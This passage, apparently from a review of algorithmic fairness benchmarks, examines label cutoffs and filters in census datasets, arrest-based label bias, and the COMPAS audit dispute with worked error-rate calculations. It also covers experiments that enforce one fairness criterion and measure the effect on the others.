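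However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Changing the cutoff also changes how common the outcome is overall and how well the features predict it, and Ding and colleagues plot accuracy and violations at each cutoff, not base rates. They also tuned the re-encoding method at $50,000, so the tuning may explain some of its behaviour at other cutoffs. The experiment does show that a ranking of fairness methods on Adult holds for a single, unusually high cutoff.

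### Two cutoffs in Communities and Crime

In Communities and Crime, researchers choose a cutoff for the groups as well as for the label. Le Quy and colleagues list the target as a violent crime rate, which is continuous, so researchers have to decide what counts as high. The protected attribute is also continuous, so communities on either side of the usual 0.06 cutoff can have nearly identical populations and still belong to different groups.

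The gap in this dataset is small only because the strict label cutoff limits how large it can be. In the version described earlier, 122 of the 1,994 communities count as high-crime, and 1,038 communities are above the 0.06 line. If all 122 were among those 1,038, the base rates would be 11.8% above the line and zero below it. The actual gap of 10.3 points is close to the largest that this label allows in that direction. If the label instead counted the upper half of communities as high-crime, the maximum would be 96 points, and the actual gap could be several times larger with the same crime figures.

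### Filters, states and years in the census tasks

The newer ACS tasks let researchers change both the cutoff and the filters in software. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022) used this to prepare the 2015 income data for California, Connecticut and Utah in four ways. The first version used the standard ACSIncome filters and the $50,000 cutoff. The second kept the same people but set the cutoff at their median income. The other two also included people who had not worked or had little or no income, on the grounds that they too belong to the population. One reused the second version's cutoff, and the other used the median of this larger group.

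The median income of the California workers was $36,000, and 43.8% of the women among them earned more than that. When the researchers added people without work or income but kept the $36,000 cutoff, the share of women above it fell to 29.4%. It fell because only about a tenth of the 65,531 added women exceeded the cutoff.

The standard filters also affect the sexes unequally, removing 43% of the women in the wider sample and 32% of the men. About half of the workers in the narrower sample have incomes above that sample's median, so roughly 55% of the men must, which puts the gap between men and women near 12 points. With the $50,000 cutoff and the standard filters, ACSIncome describes pay among people who work. It leaves out any difference between men and women in who works at all, which a researcher studying economic inequality might well want to include.

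Lucchesi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each version. In California the difference between men's and women's selection rates changed significantly with the preparation, but in Connecticut and Utah it did not. In Utah the difference in true positive rates changed significantly between $50,000 and each of the other three preparations, while in Connecticut it varied much less.

Some filters in the ACS tasks are meant to make prediction harder. More than 90% of the general population lives at the same address as a year earlier, which would leave little to predict, so Ding and colleagues restricted ACSMobility to young adults, for whom the figure is 74%. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the resulting base rates describe only young adults.

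Evidence on how the gaps vary between states and years is less direct, because Ding and colleagues report model results rather than base rates. They trained a separate income classifier for each state and adjusted its decisions to reach demographic parity by race. This reduced accuracy by under 1% in some states and closer to 5% in others. A classifier that met demographic parity in its own state often failed to meet it in another.

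Time made less difference. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy on each later year up to 2018, while the difference in selection rates stayed almost constant. This does not show that the base-rate gap was constant too, because selection rates depend only on the model's predictions. If one group's incomes had risen much faster but the recorded features had not changed, a fixed model would have produced the same selection rates. The violation of equal opportunity, which does depend on actual incomes, was also stable. That is somewhat better evidence of a constant base-rate gap, though it concerns only people with incomes above the cutoff.

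### Arrest is not offending

Correcting a file or moving a cutoff doesn't settle whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that pretrial risk assessment data contain many measurement biases and errors, and that papers using them as benchmarks ignore how criminal justice works. They flag the outcome, a new arrest or a failure to appear in court, for both label bias and measurement bias. They also question the other columns. Race is often recorded from an official's observation instead of the defendant's own report, and criminal history consists of past arrests and convictions, which may reflect racial bias.

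Police miss many offences, and they may miss fewer in one group than in another. Barenstein makes the same point about COMPAS and adds that heavier policing can raise the re-arrest rate and that arrests outside Florida may be missing from the records. The score may also affect the label, because judges sometimes consult COMPAS when they set bail, and Barenstein cites research finding that longer detention before trial changes whether people are arrested again.

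In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 600 people in each group commit an offence. Police arrest three quarters of the offenders in group A, half of those in group B, and no innocent people. A classifier marks 400 offenders and 100 other people in each group as high risk. Within each group, offenders marked as high risk are arrested at the same rate as other offenders.

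| | Group A, offending | Group B, offending | Group A, re-arrest | Group B, re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| FPR | 25% | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| FNR | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The classifier satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds when its marks are judged by who offended, but violates both when the same marks are judged by who was re-arrested. Much of the apparent error comes from offenders whom the classifier marked correctly but the police never caught, and group B has twice as many of them.

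We can't tell from the COMPAS data whether something like this happened in Broward County. If the two groups offended equally often, and assuming again that police arrested only offenders, the corrected re-arrest rates would mean that police caught Black offenders about 1.4 times as often as white offenders. Unequal detection could also hide a real difference in offending. Fabris and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between what researchers want to measure and what they observe. They warn that if the mismatch is uneven across groups, an algorithm's true fairness may differ a lot from its measured fairness.

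None of this is an objection to the impossibility theorems. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, point out that the proof for scores doesn't require knowing the true outcomes, so the theorem holds whatever they are. Chouldechova's identity likewise applies whether the label is re-arrest, offending or even "low risk", as long as all the rates are calculated from the same label.

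The reply is right, but it does not refute the critique, because the theorems apply to one label at a time. In the example, they force a conflict between the fairness criteria for re-arrest but not for offending. An experiment on COMPAS can show that a classifier's error rates and PPV conflict for re-arrest, but concluding that they also conflict for offending would require evidence about how offences are detected. Zehlike and colleagues restrict where their method for balancing the criteria should be applied, because recorded outcomes may be skewed against a protected group, and they give criminal justice as an example.

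## Observation of a deployed score: COMPAS in Broward County

Unlike most of the standard datasets, the COMPAS file records both a score that officials were using at the time and what later happened to the people scored. Researchers can therefore compute the score's error rates without training a classifier. ProPublica did this in its May 2016 story "Machine Bias" and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the same data showed no bias.

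### How ProPublica built the audit

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because Broward County used the score mainly for pretrial release decisions. It matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth, and found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases.

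COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica merged medium and high into one "higher risk" category because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they committed a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking. It did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

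The comparison of error rates used 7,214 people, a number inflated by a cutoff mistake that Barenstein later found. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and later re-arrest. The model's coefficients give this figure for its reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest. The coefficients give a smaller percentage for people who were already likely to score high.

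### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing predictive parity. Among both Black and white defendants, about 60% of those rated as higher risk were arrested again. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions.

COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so other researchers tested whether a given score corresponds to the same re-arrest rate in both groups. These papers call this property calibration, but it is sufficiency in the terms used earlier. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, predicted re-arrest for 5,278 defendants. With only age and sex held constant, the odds of re-arrest were 1.45 times higher for Black defendants than white defendants. Adding the COMPAS score reduced this ratio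 to 1.09, which was not statistically significant, and the score predicted re-arrest about equally strongly in both groups. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of how Broward County used the scales, but an audit of a deployed score has to examine the people who are actually scored.

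The score does much worse on sufficiency when the groups are men and women. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that women who scored 7 reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men who scored 5. More than 60% of men who scored 7 reoffended.

### The rates, from the counts

ProPublica published the full confusion table for each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
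|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, re-arrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not re-arrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, re-arrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not re-arrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Adding TP and FN gives 1,901 Black and 966 white defendants with a new arrest, which leaves 1,795 and 1,488 without one. Adding TP and FP gives 2,174 Black and 854 white defendants rated as higher risk, and dividing the counts gives the rates.

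| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% | 12.1 |
| PPV | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% | 3.8 |
| False omission rate | 532/1,522 = 35.0% | 461/1,600 = 28.8% | 6.1 |
| FNR | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% | 19.7 |
| FPR | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% | 21.4 |
| Selection rate | 2,174/3,696 = 58.8% | 854/2,454 = 34.8% | 24.0 |

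COMPAS meets none of these criteria exactly. It comes within four points of predictive parity and misses equal FPR, equal FNR and demographic parity by about 20 points or more. With a tolerance of five points, it satisfies only predictive parity, and only without Barenstein's correction.

The denominators are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its reply to Northpointe. It wrote that 45% of the Black defendants in the higher-risk category "were misclassified", compared with 23% of the white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who were rated as higher risk. Among defendants rated as higher risk, the share with no new arrest was slightly lower for Black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (41%).

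ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake with likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR). The ratio is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But the ratio only measures how much a higher score raises the odds of re-arrest. Before the score is considered, those odds are 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for Black defendants. Multiplying by the ratios raises them to 1.45 and 1.70.

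### Why the match with the identity is no test

Chouldechova's identity makes the FPR the product of three factors: the odds of the outcome, (1 − PPV)/PPV, and 1 − FNR. With the COMPAS counts, these are:

Black defendants: 1,901/1,795 × 805/1,369 × 1,369/1,901 = 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 966/1,488 × 349/505 × 505/966 = 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Both products equal the FPRs in the table, as they would with any counts, even invented ones. In the first line, 1,901 and 1,369 each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave 805/1,795, which is the FPR by definition. The second line cancels in the same way. A mismatch could only have meant an arithmetic error, so the match is not evidence from the data for the theorem.

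The audit shows which fairness criteria COMPAS missed and by how much, which the algebra alone does not determine. COMPAS could have had equal error rates and very different positive predictive values.

### Where the difference in false positive rates comes from

Black defendants' FPR is 1.91 times white defendants'. Dividing each factor in the first line by its counterpart in the second splits this ratio into three parts:

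1.91 = 1.63 (odds of re-arrest) × 1.38 (1 − FNR) × 0.85 (PPV)

If PPV and FNR were equal across groups, the difference in base rates would make the FPR 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The lower FNR for Black defendants multiplies this ratio by 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV reduces it somewhat.

In percentage points, each factor's contribution to the FPR gap depends on the order in which the factors are changed. If Black defendants had white defendants' PPV and FNR, their FPR would be 38.3%, which is 14.8 points above the white rate. Lowering their FNR to its actual value then adds 14.4 points, and raising their PPV to its actual value removes 7.9. If white defendants instead had Black defendants' PPV and FNR, the FPRs would differ by 17.4 points. The base rates therefore account for roughly 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap when PPV and FNR are held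 equal at either group's values. The ratio of 1.63 is safer to quote because it is the same in both cases.

The split also depends on the cutoff. Northpointe complained that merging medium with high risk inflated the FPR, and Flores and colleagues give the counts for both cutoffs in their smaller file. When only scores of 8 to 10 count as positive, the FPRs fall to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference shrinks to 9 points, but the ratio grows to 2.93, with factors of 1.71 from the base-rate odds, 1.94 from the FNRs and 0.88 from the PPVs. The unequal FNRs therefore contribute more to the ratio at this cutoff than the unequal base rates do.

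ProPublica also pointed out that COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, more than the 51% who were re-arrested, but only 35% of white defendants, fewer than the 39% who were re-arrested. This contrast disappears at the higher cutoff, where 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants are rated higher risk, far below the re-arrest rate in both groups.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues argue that the disparity in FPR was guaranteed. If each risk category has the same re-arrest rate in both groups, and one group has a higher base rate overall, then a larger share of that group must be in the higher category, including a larger share of its members who don't reoffend. This condition does guarantee the direction of the disparity, but the COMPAS categories meet it only approximately, which affects the disparity's size. If the re-arrest rates had been exactly equal, at the combined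 figures of 62% for higher risk and 32% for low risk, COMPAS would have had to rate 65% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants as higher risk to match the actual base rates. That gives FPRs of 51% and 16%. The disparity would have been 35 points instead of 21, so for these two categories, meeting Northpointe's standard more exactly would have strengthened ProPublica's complaint.

### Error rates and the distribution of risk

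Corbett-Davies and Goel object to using error rates as evidence of bias. They define each person's risk as the probability of the outcome given everything recorded about that person. A decision-maker who treats everyone alike picks one threshold and detains everyone whose risk exceeds it. Each group's error rates then depend on how risk is distributed within the group, and groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions.

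In a small example, everyone has a risk of either 60% or 20%, and in both groups the rule marks everyone whose risk is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |
| FNR | 100/400 = 25% | 160/280 = 57% |

The FPR is three times as high in group A, although the rule doesn't use group membership and the risk estimates are exactly right. The FNRs differ too, and both gaps come from the groups' difference in risk. The split in the previous section is only arithmetic and doesn't identify causes, so the factor of 1.38 for the FNRs in the COMPAS data need not have a cause separate from the difference in risk.

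ProPublica's regression has much the same weakness, because it controls for whether a person was later re-arrested rather than for risk. In the example, the rule marks people in group A more often than people in group B with the same outcome, so a regression that controlled for the outcome would find an effect of group membership even though the rule does not take group into account. ProPublica also controlled for several other characteristics, but COMPAS uses more than 100 factors.

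Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because average error rates depend on people far from the threshold, while unequal treatment shows up at the threshold. A higher FPR could mean that a group faces a stricter threshold or that it has a higher base rate. It also doesn't show that the predictions are worse for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel trained their own model of violent re-arrest on the Broward data. Its FPR was much higher for Black defendants, but it ranked them by risk about as accurately as it ranked white defendants (an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, where 0.5 is chance). They could equalize the FPRs by making the scores of Black defendants less accurate until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance.

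Equalizing the FPRs with separate thresholds creates a different problem, because a court would detain some defendants while releasing others at higher risk. Suppose 25% is the right threshold for detention, meaning that four detentions are acceptable to prevent one violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equal FPRs would require thresholds of 17% and 31%. They assign the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because a lower threshold would raise the FPR that is already higher. They also say later that white defendants would face the overly strict threshold. With the thresholds swapped, a court would detain a white defendant at 20% risk and release a Black defendant at 30%.

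An FPR can fall even while a group's situation gets worse. In another of their examples, police begin arresting Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them as low risk. If this added 500 people to ProPublica's table, all rated low risk and with no later arrest, the FPR for Black defendants would drop from 45% to 35%.

The objection is convincing in that a gap in FPR is weak evidence that a score treats equally risky people differently. But it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because it depends on sound risk estimates, and those are doubtful if arrests are an uneven record of offending. Sufficiency doesn't establish fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. Its scores can be calibrated and still exclude creditworthy Black applicants.

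### Unequal errors as a harm

Many critics of COMPAS object that the score's mistakes harm people who would not have reoffended, and that more of the people harmed are Black. They object to the harm itself, rather than using the FPR to detect something else, and explaining how the harm came about does not remove it. Andrew Gelman, a statistician whom ProPublica consulted, said the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". In ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the computer scientist Nathan Srebro objects that one group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

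Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that penalty times the difference in false positive rate (FPR). With the COMPAS figures, if the penalty were 100 extra days in custody, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend an average of 21 more days in custody than their white counterparts. In her simulation of sentences based on Pennsylvania's guidelines, Black defendants received longer sentences on average, whether or not they reoffended, except for the most serious charges, where the samples were small. The disparity in FPR persisted among defendants with few prior offences.

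Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity deserves less weight because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which in ProPublica's table is 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. At this cutoff, COMPAS's errors are mostly too severe for Black defendants and mostly too lenient for white defendants. Hellman treats such an imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, so her position is compatible with much of what Corbett-Davies and Goel say. Huq (2019) would set the formal criteria aside and judge a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification.

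The two sides disagree most clearly about remedies. Lowering Black defendants' FPR to the white level, with PPV at the white rate of 59%, would raise their FNR from 28% to about 68%. Chouldechova prefers, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ. When she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups, PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel would regard this as holding equally risky people to different standards.

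A court could also reduce the harm without changing the score, since the harm depends on the penalty as well as the FPR. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues defend equal treatment at equal scores, but they say the disparity creates an obligation to look for other policies, and they suggest replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

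## Classifiers trained on the datasets: which criterion fails

On most datasets other than COMPAS, researchers have to train the classifier themselves. They usually set aside some rows, train a model on the rest, and compute each group's selection and error rates on the rows they set aside. Then they enforce one fairness criterion and measure again. Pre-processing methods enforce the criterion by changing the training data, in-processing methods by adding a constraint or penalty to training, and post-processing methods by adjusting a finished model's outputs, often with a different threshold for each group.

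Measurements before the change show which criteria an ordinary model violates, and measurements after it show what enforcing one criterion does to the others.

### One kind of model, five datasets

Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the rows in each of their datasets and tested it on the other 30%. They report error rates for each group but not PPV, so readers have to calculate it from the error rates and base rates.

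Per 1,000 people, Adult has 37 women with high incomes, 288 other women, 211 men with high incomes and 464 other men. The model's TPR is 31.9% for women and 30.1% for men, and its FPR is 4.8% for women and 5.7% for men. That gives:

Women: 11.8 true positives and 13.8 false positives, so PPV = 11.8/25.6 = 46%

Men: 63.4 true positives and 26.6 false positives, so PPV = 63.4/90.0 = 70%

The error rates almost match, so the PPVs have to differ. On COMPAS, the error rates differ instead. The TPR is 60.0% for Black defendants and 20.6% for white defendants, and the FPR is 32.1% compared with 6.9%. Per 1,000 defendants, 315 Black and 155 white defendants were re-arrested, and 287 Black and 243 white defendants were not.

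Black defendants: 188.9 true positives and 92.0 false positives, so PPV = 188.9/280.9 = 67%

White defendants: 31.9 true positives and 16.8 false positives, so PPV = 31.9/48.7 = 65%

These PPVs are approximate because they combine error rates from the test rows with base rates from the whole dataset. The approximation seems good, though, since it gives selection-rate gaps of 5.5 points on Adult and 34.4 on COMPAS, close to the 5.6 and 34.0 that Le Quy and colleagues measured.

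The same calculation works for three more datasets. The group with the higher base rate comes first in each row.

| Dataset | Groups | Base-rate gap (points) | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Census | Men, women | 29.9 | 84%, 70% | 31%, 8% | 82%, 81% |
| Adult | Men, women | 19.9 | 30%, 32% | 6%, 5% | 70%, 46% |
| Law School | White, non-white | 19.8 | 99.6%, 91% | 89%, 47% | 93%, 83% |
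| COMPAS | Black, white | 13.4 | 60%, 21% | 32%, 7% | 67%, 65% |
| KDD Census-Income | Men, women | 7.5 | 22%, 18% | 0.7%, 0.4% | 77%, 55% |

The size of the base-rate gap does not predict which criterion fails. Dutch Census has the largest gap and comes within a point of predictive parity, while KDD Census-Income has the smallest and misses it by more than 20 points. Adult and Law School have almost identical gaps, but the groups' false positive rates differ by one point on Adult and by 42 on Law School. Unequal base rates force some disparity unless prediction is perfect, and the classifier determines which criteria it affects.

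The base rates also don't determine how large the disparity is. On COMPAS, the model's FPR is 4.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The decomposition used in the audit of the deployed score splits this ratio into 1.72 (odds of re-arrest) × 2.91 (TPR) × 0.92 (PPV), so most of it comes from the unequal TPRs. The deployed score's ratio was only 1.91 at ProPublica's cutoff.

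### What ordinary training tends to satisfy

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give a general reason to expect the pattern seen on COMPAS and Dutch Census. They prove that a model trained only to predict well will be close to calibrated within groups if it predicts nearly as well as possible. A score's excess loss is the difference between its average loss and that of the best possible score, which gives the true probability of the outcome for each combination of features and group. With squared error as the loss, the average miscalibration within groups is at most 4 × √(excess loss), so an excess loss of 0.0001 limits it to four percentage points.

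Error rates behave differently. The average scores of people with the same outcome differ between groups by an amount that is at least

C × Q − 2 × √(excess loss)

Here Q is the average distance between a person's group base rate and the overall base rate, and C is the share of the outcome's variance that the features and group leave unexplained. As the model improves, the second term approaches zero and the first remains. The first term is zero only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, the same exceptions as in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Q is about 9 percentage points for Adult by sex and 6 for COMPAS by race, and C is below one, so the guaranteed disparity is modest, though actual disparities can be much larger.

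Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on Adult and the Broward County data. On Adult, men and women with similar scores had similar rates of high income, and the same held across racial groups. Leaving sex and race out of the features made calibration only slightly worse. Adding training rows reduced the violation of sufficiency but not the violation of separation.

That seems to contradict the Adult result above, where the PPVs differed by 24 points. A cutoff can produce unequal PPVs even from calibrated scores, but calibration limits how low they can be. If everyone marked positive has a score of at least 50% and the scores are calibrated for women, women's PPV cannot be below 50%. It was 46%, so the model would have been more accurate for women if it had marked none of them positive.

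The model was also weak overall, with an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 75% for predicting a low income for everyone and 85% for the logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained on Adult. So the near-equal error rates are probably a property of this model rather than of Adult.

### Perfect fairness scores from useless classifiers

The logistic regression marked nobody positive on Credit Card Default or Diabetes and everybody positive on OULAD, so its selection rates and error rates were exactly equal across groups on all three datasets. Le Quy and colleagues therefore list these datasets, along with Ricci, as having the best possible value for equalized odds.

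Accuracy was 78% on Credit Card Default, 76% on Diabetes and 68% on OULAD, which doesn't reveal the problem. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, does reveal it, because it is 50% for any classifier that gives everyone the same prediction, and it was 50% on all three datasets. PPV is undefined when nobody is marked positive and equals the base rate when everybody is. On OULAD, the PPVs would therefore be about 69% for women and 67% for men. That gap is within most tolerances, so the classifier would pass every criterion in this comparison despite giving everyone the same prediction.

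A classifier can also collapse for only one group. In the smaller COMPAS file on violent re-arrest, the model flagged none of the white defendants who were re-arrested. Its FPR for white defendants was 0.25%, or about one person in the test rows, so their PPV would be calculated from that one person.

Some fairness methods themselves collapse the labels into a single class. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compares four ways of altering training data. One of them, learned fair representations, often removed every positive label from Adult and COMPAS and made every label positive in German Credit. Its fairness scores were ideal, so a benchmark that ranked methods by fairness alone would have put it first, even though a model could learn nothing from the labels.

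### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Early experiments on enforcing criteria tested how much of equalized odds a score could satisfy while staying calibrated. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated score can also satisfy one error-rate constraint, such as equal FPR, equal FNR or an equal weighted sum of the two. Adding a different second constraint makes it impossible again to satisfy them all.

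"On Fairness and Calibration" defines the generalized FPR as the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalized FNR as one minus the average score of people with it. To equalize one of these rates, its method makes predictions worse for the group with the lower rate by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the group's base rate.

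Suppose group A has a base rate of 50% and a generalized FPR of 20%, while group B has a base rate of 30% and a generalized FPR of 12.9%. If every member of group B received a score of 0.30, its generalized FPR would be 30%. To reach 20%, the method has to withhold the real score from a fraction

(20 − 12.9)/(30 − 12.9) = 42%

of group B. Calibration fixes the generalized FNRs in this example at 20% for group A and 30% for group B beforehand. Withholding raises group B's to 47%, so equalizing one error rate widens the difference in the other from 10 points to 27. If group A's generalized FPR had been above 30%, no amount of withholding would have been enough.

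Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, and the result was different each time.

| Dataset | Groups | Rate to equalize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women, men | FNR | Possible, but the difference in FPR grew |
| Heart disease, 906 adults | Middle-aged, older | Weighted sum, a false negative counting three times as much as a false positive | Possible with little change, since the groups were nearly equal already |
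| COMPAS | Black, white | FPR | Impossible without better predictions for Black defendants |

On COMPAS, white defendants' scores would have had to become worse than if every white defendant had simply been given the white base rate. With the base rates in ProPublica's file, 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, this happens whenever calibrated scores for re-arrested Black defendants average less than 0.63. COMPAS doesn't separate people well enough to reach that average.

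Even where the method works, it is hard to defend in a courtroom or a hospital because it ignores information about randomly chosen people, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledged. They also proved that, given the best calibrated scores available, no other method can meet the same two requirements with lower error rates. They suggested that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. The fairness toolkit AIF360 still includes a version of their method.

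### Enforcing one criterion and measuring the others

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) shows the conflict more cleanly. The paper is mainly about a method for meeting several criteria at once, but its comparisons include an existing post-processing method that enforces either demographic parity or equalized odds. Jiang and Dobriban trained a small neural network on COMPAS and ACSIncome, used separate rows to choose the adjustments, and tested on a third set. The figures below are averages over 50 random seeds. Each figure after accuracy is the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points. ACSIncome has five groups.

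| Data and constraint | Accuracy | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 67% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 67% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| ACSIncome, none | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 |
| ACSIncome, equalized odds | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 |

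On COMPAS, either constraint roughly doubled the difference in PPV. On ACSIncome, the difference was already large and grew by at least ten points. Accuracy fell by only one point in every case, so a study that reported only accuracy and the enforced criterion would have shown almost no downside to these constraints.

Demographic parity and equalized odds appear compatible on COMPAS, where enforcing the first brought the error rates of the two races within four points of each other. This is because the classifier is weak and the base-rate gap is moderate. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 27% for both races satisfies equalized odds and has an accuracy of about 67%. Its selection rates differ by the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), or 13.4 × 0.33 = 4.4 points, while its PPVs are 71% and 59%, a difference of 12 points. With a tolerance of five points, it would therefore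 pass demographic parity but fail predictive parity.

Adult has a wider base-rate gap, and two methods tested on it each left a larger difference on the criterion they did not target. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports differences between men and women in selection rates and in a measure of error rates labelled "EO". A demographic parity method left a difference of 1.3 points in selection rates and 20 points in EO. Post-processing aimed at EO left 2.1 points in EO and 5.8 points in selection rates.

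The method proposed in that paper left gaps of less than 2.5 points on both measures, with an accuracy of 83.3%. This probably doesn't resolve the conflict, because the error-rate measure most likely covers TPR alone, so the FPRs can still differ. If both the TPRs and the FPRs were that close between groups, Adult's base rates would keep TPR − FPR below about 24 points, and accuracy could not exceed roughly 82%.

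### One post-processing method in eight domains

Most such experiments cover two or three datasets. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, a method from the Fairlearn toolkit that chooses a threshold for each group, to eight evaluations in criminal justice, income, law school, consumer lending, farm lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Narla trained logistic regression and gradient boosting in all eight and random forests in five, for 21 combinations of model and domain. Each combination was run once with demographic parity enforced and once with equalized odds.

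The table shows the largest difference between groups for gradient boosting, in percentage points, before and after enforcing the criterion named in each column.

| Evaluation | Groups | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
| ACS income | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law School | Race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Benchmark collection | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
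| Lending Club loans | Income | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Farm loans | Business type | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 |
| Medical use survey | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| School mathematics | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 |

The demographic parity constraint reduced the disparity it targeted in 12 of the 21 combinations, and the equalized odds constraint did so in 15. Narla concludes that the benefit depends on the initial disparity. Enforcing demographic parity reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates initially differed by more than 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they differed by less than 5.

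Further checks strengthen the finding for large disparities. Four of the five failures were on COMPAS and the ACS data, where very small groups determined the largest difference between groups. The COMPAS test rows included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, all four failures became improvements. The fifth failure was a random forest that had fitted its training rows almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those rows worked poorly on new ones. With thresholds chosen on separate rows, its disparity fell from 23.5 points to 0.7. However, five of the 14 cases use the same Law School data twice, because the benchmark collection's headline results come from the same file.

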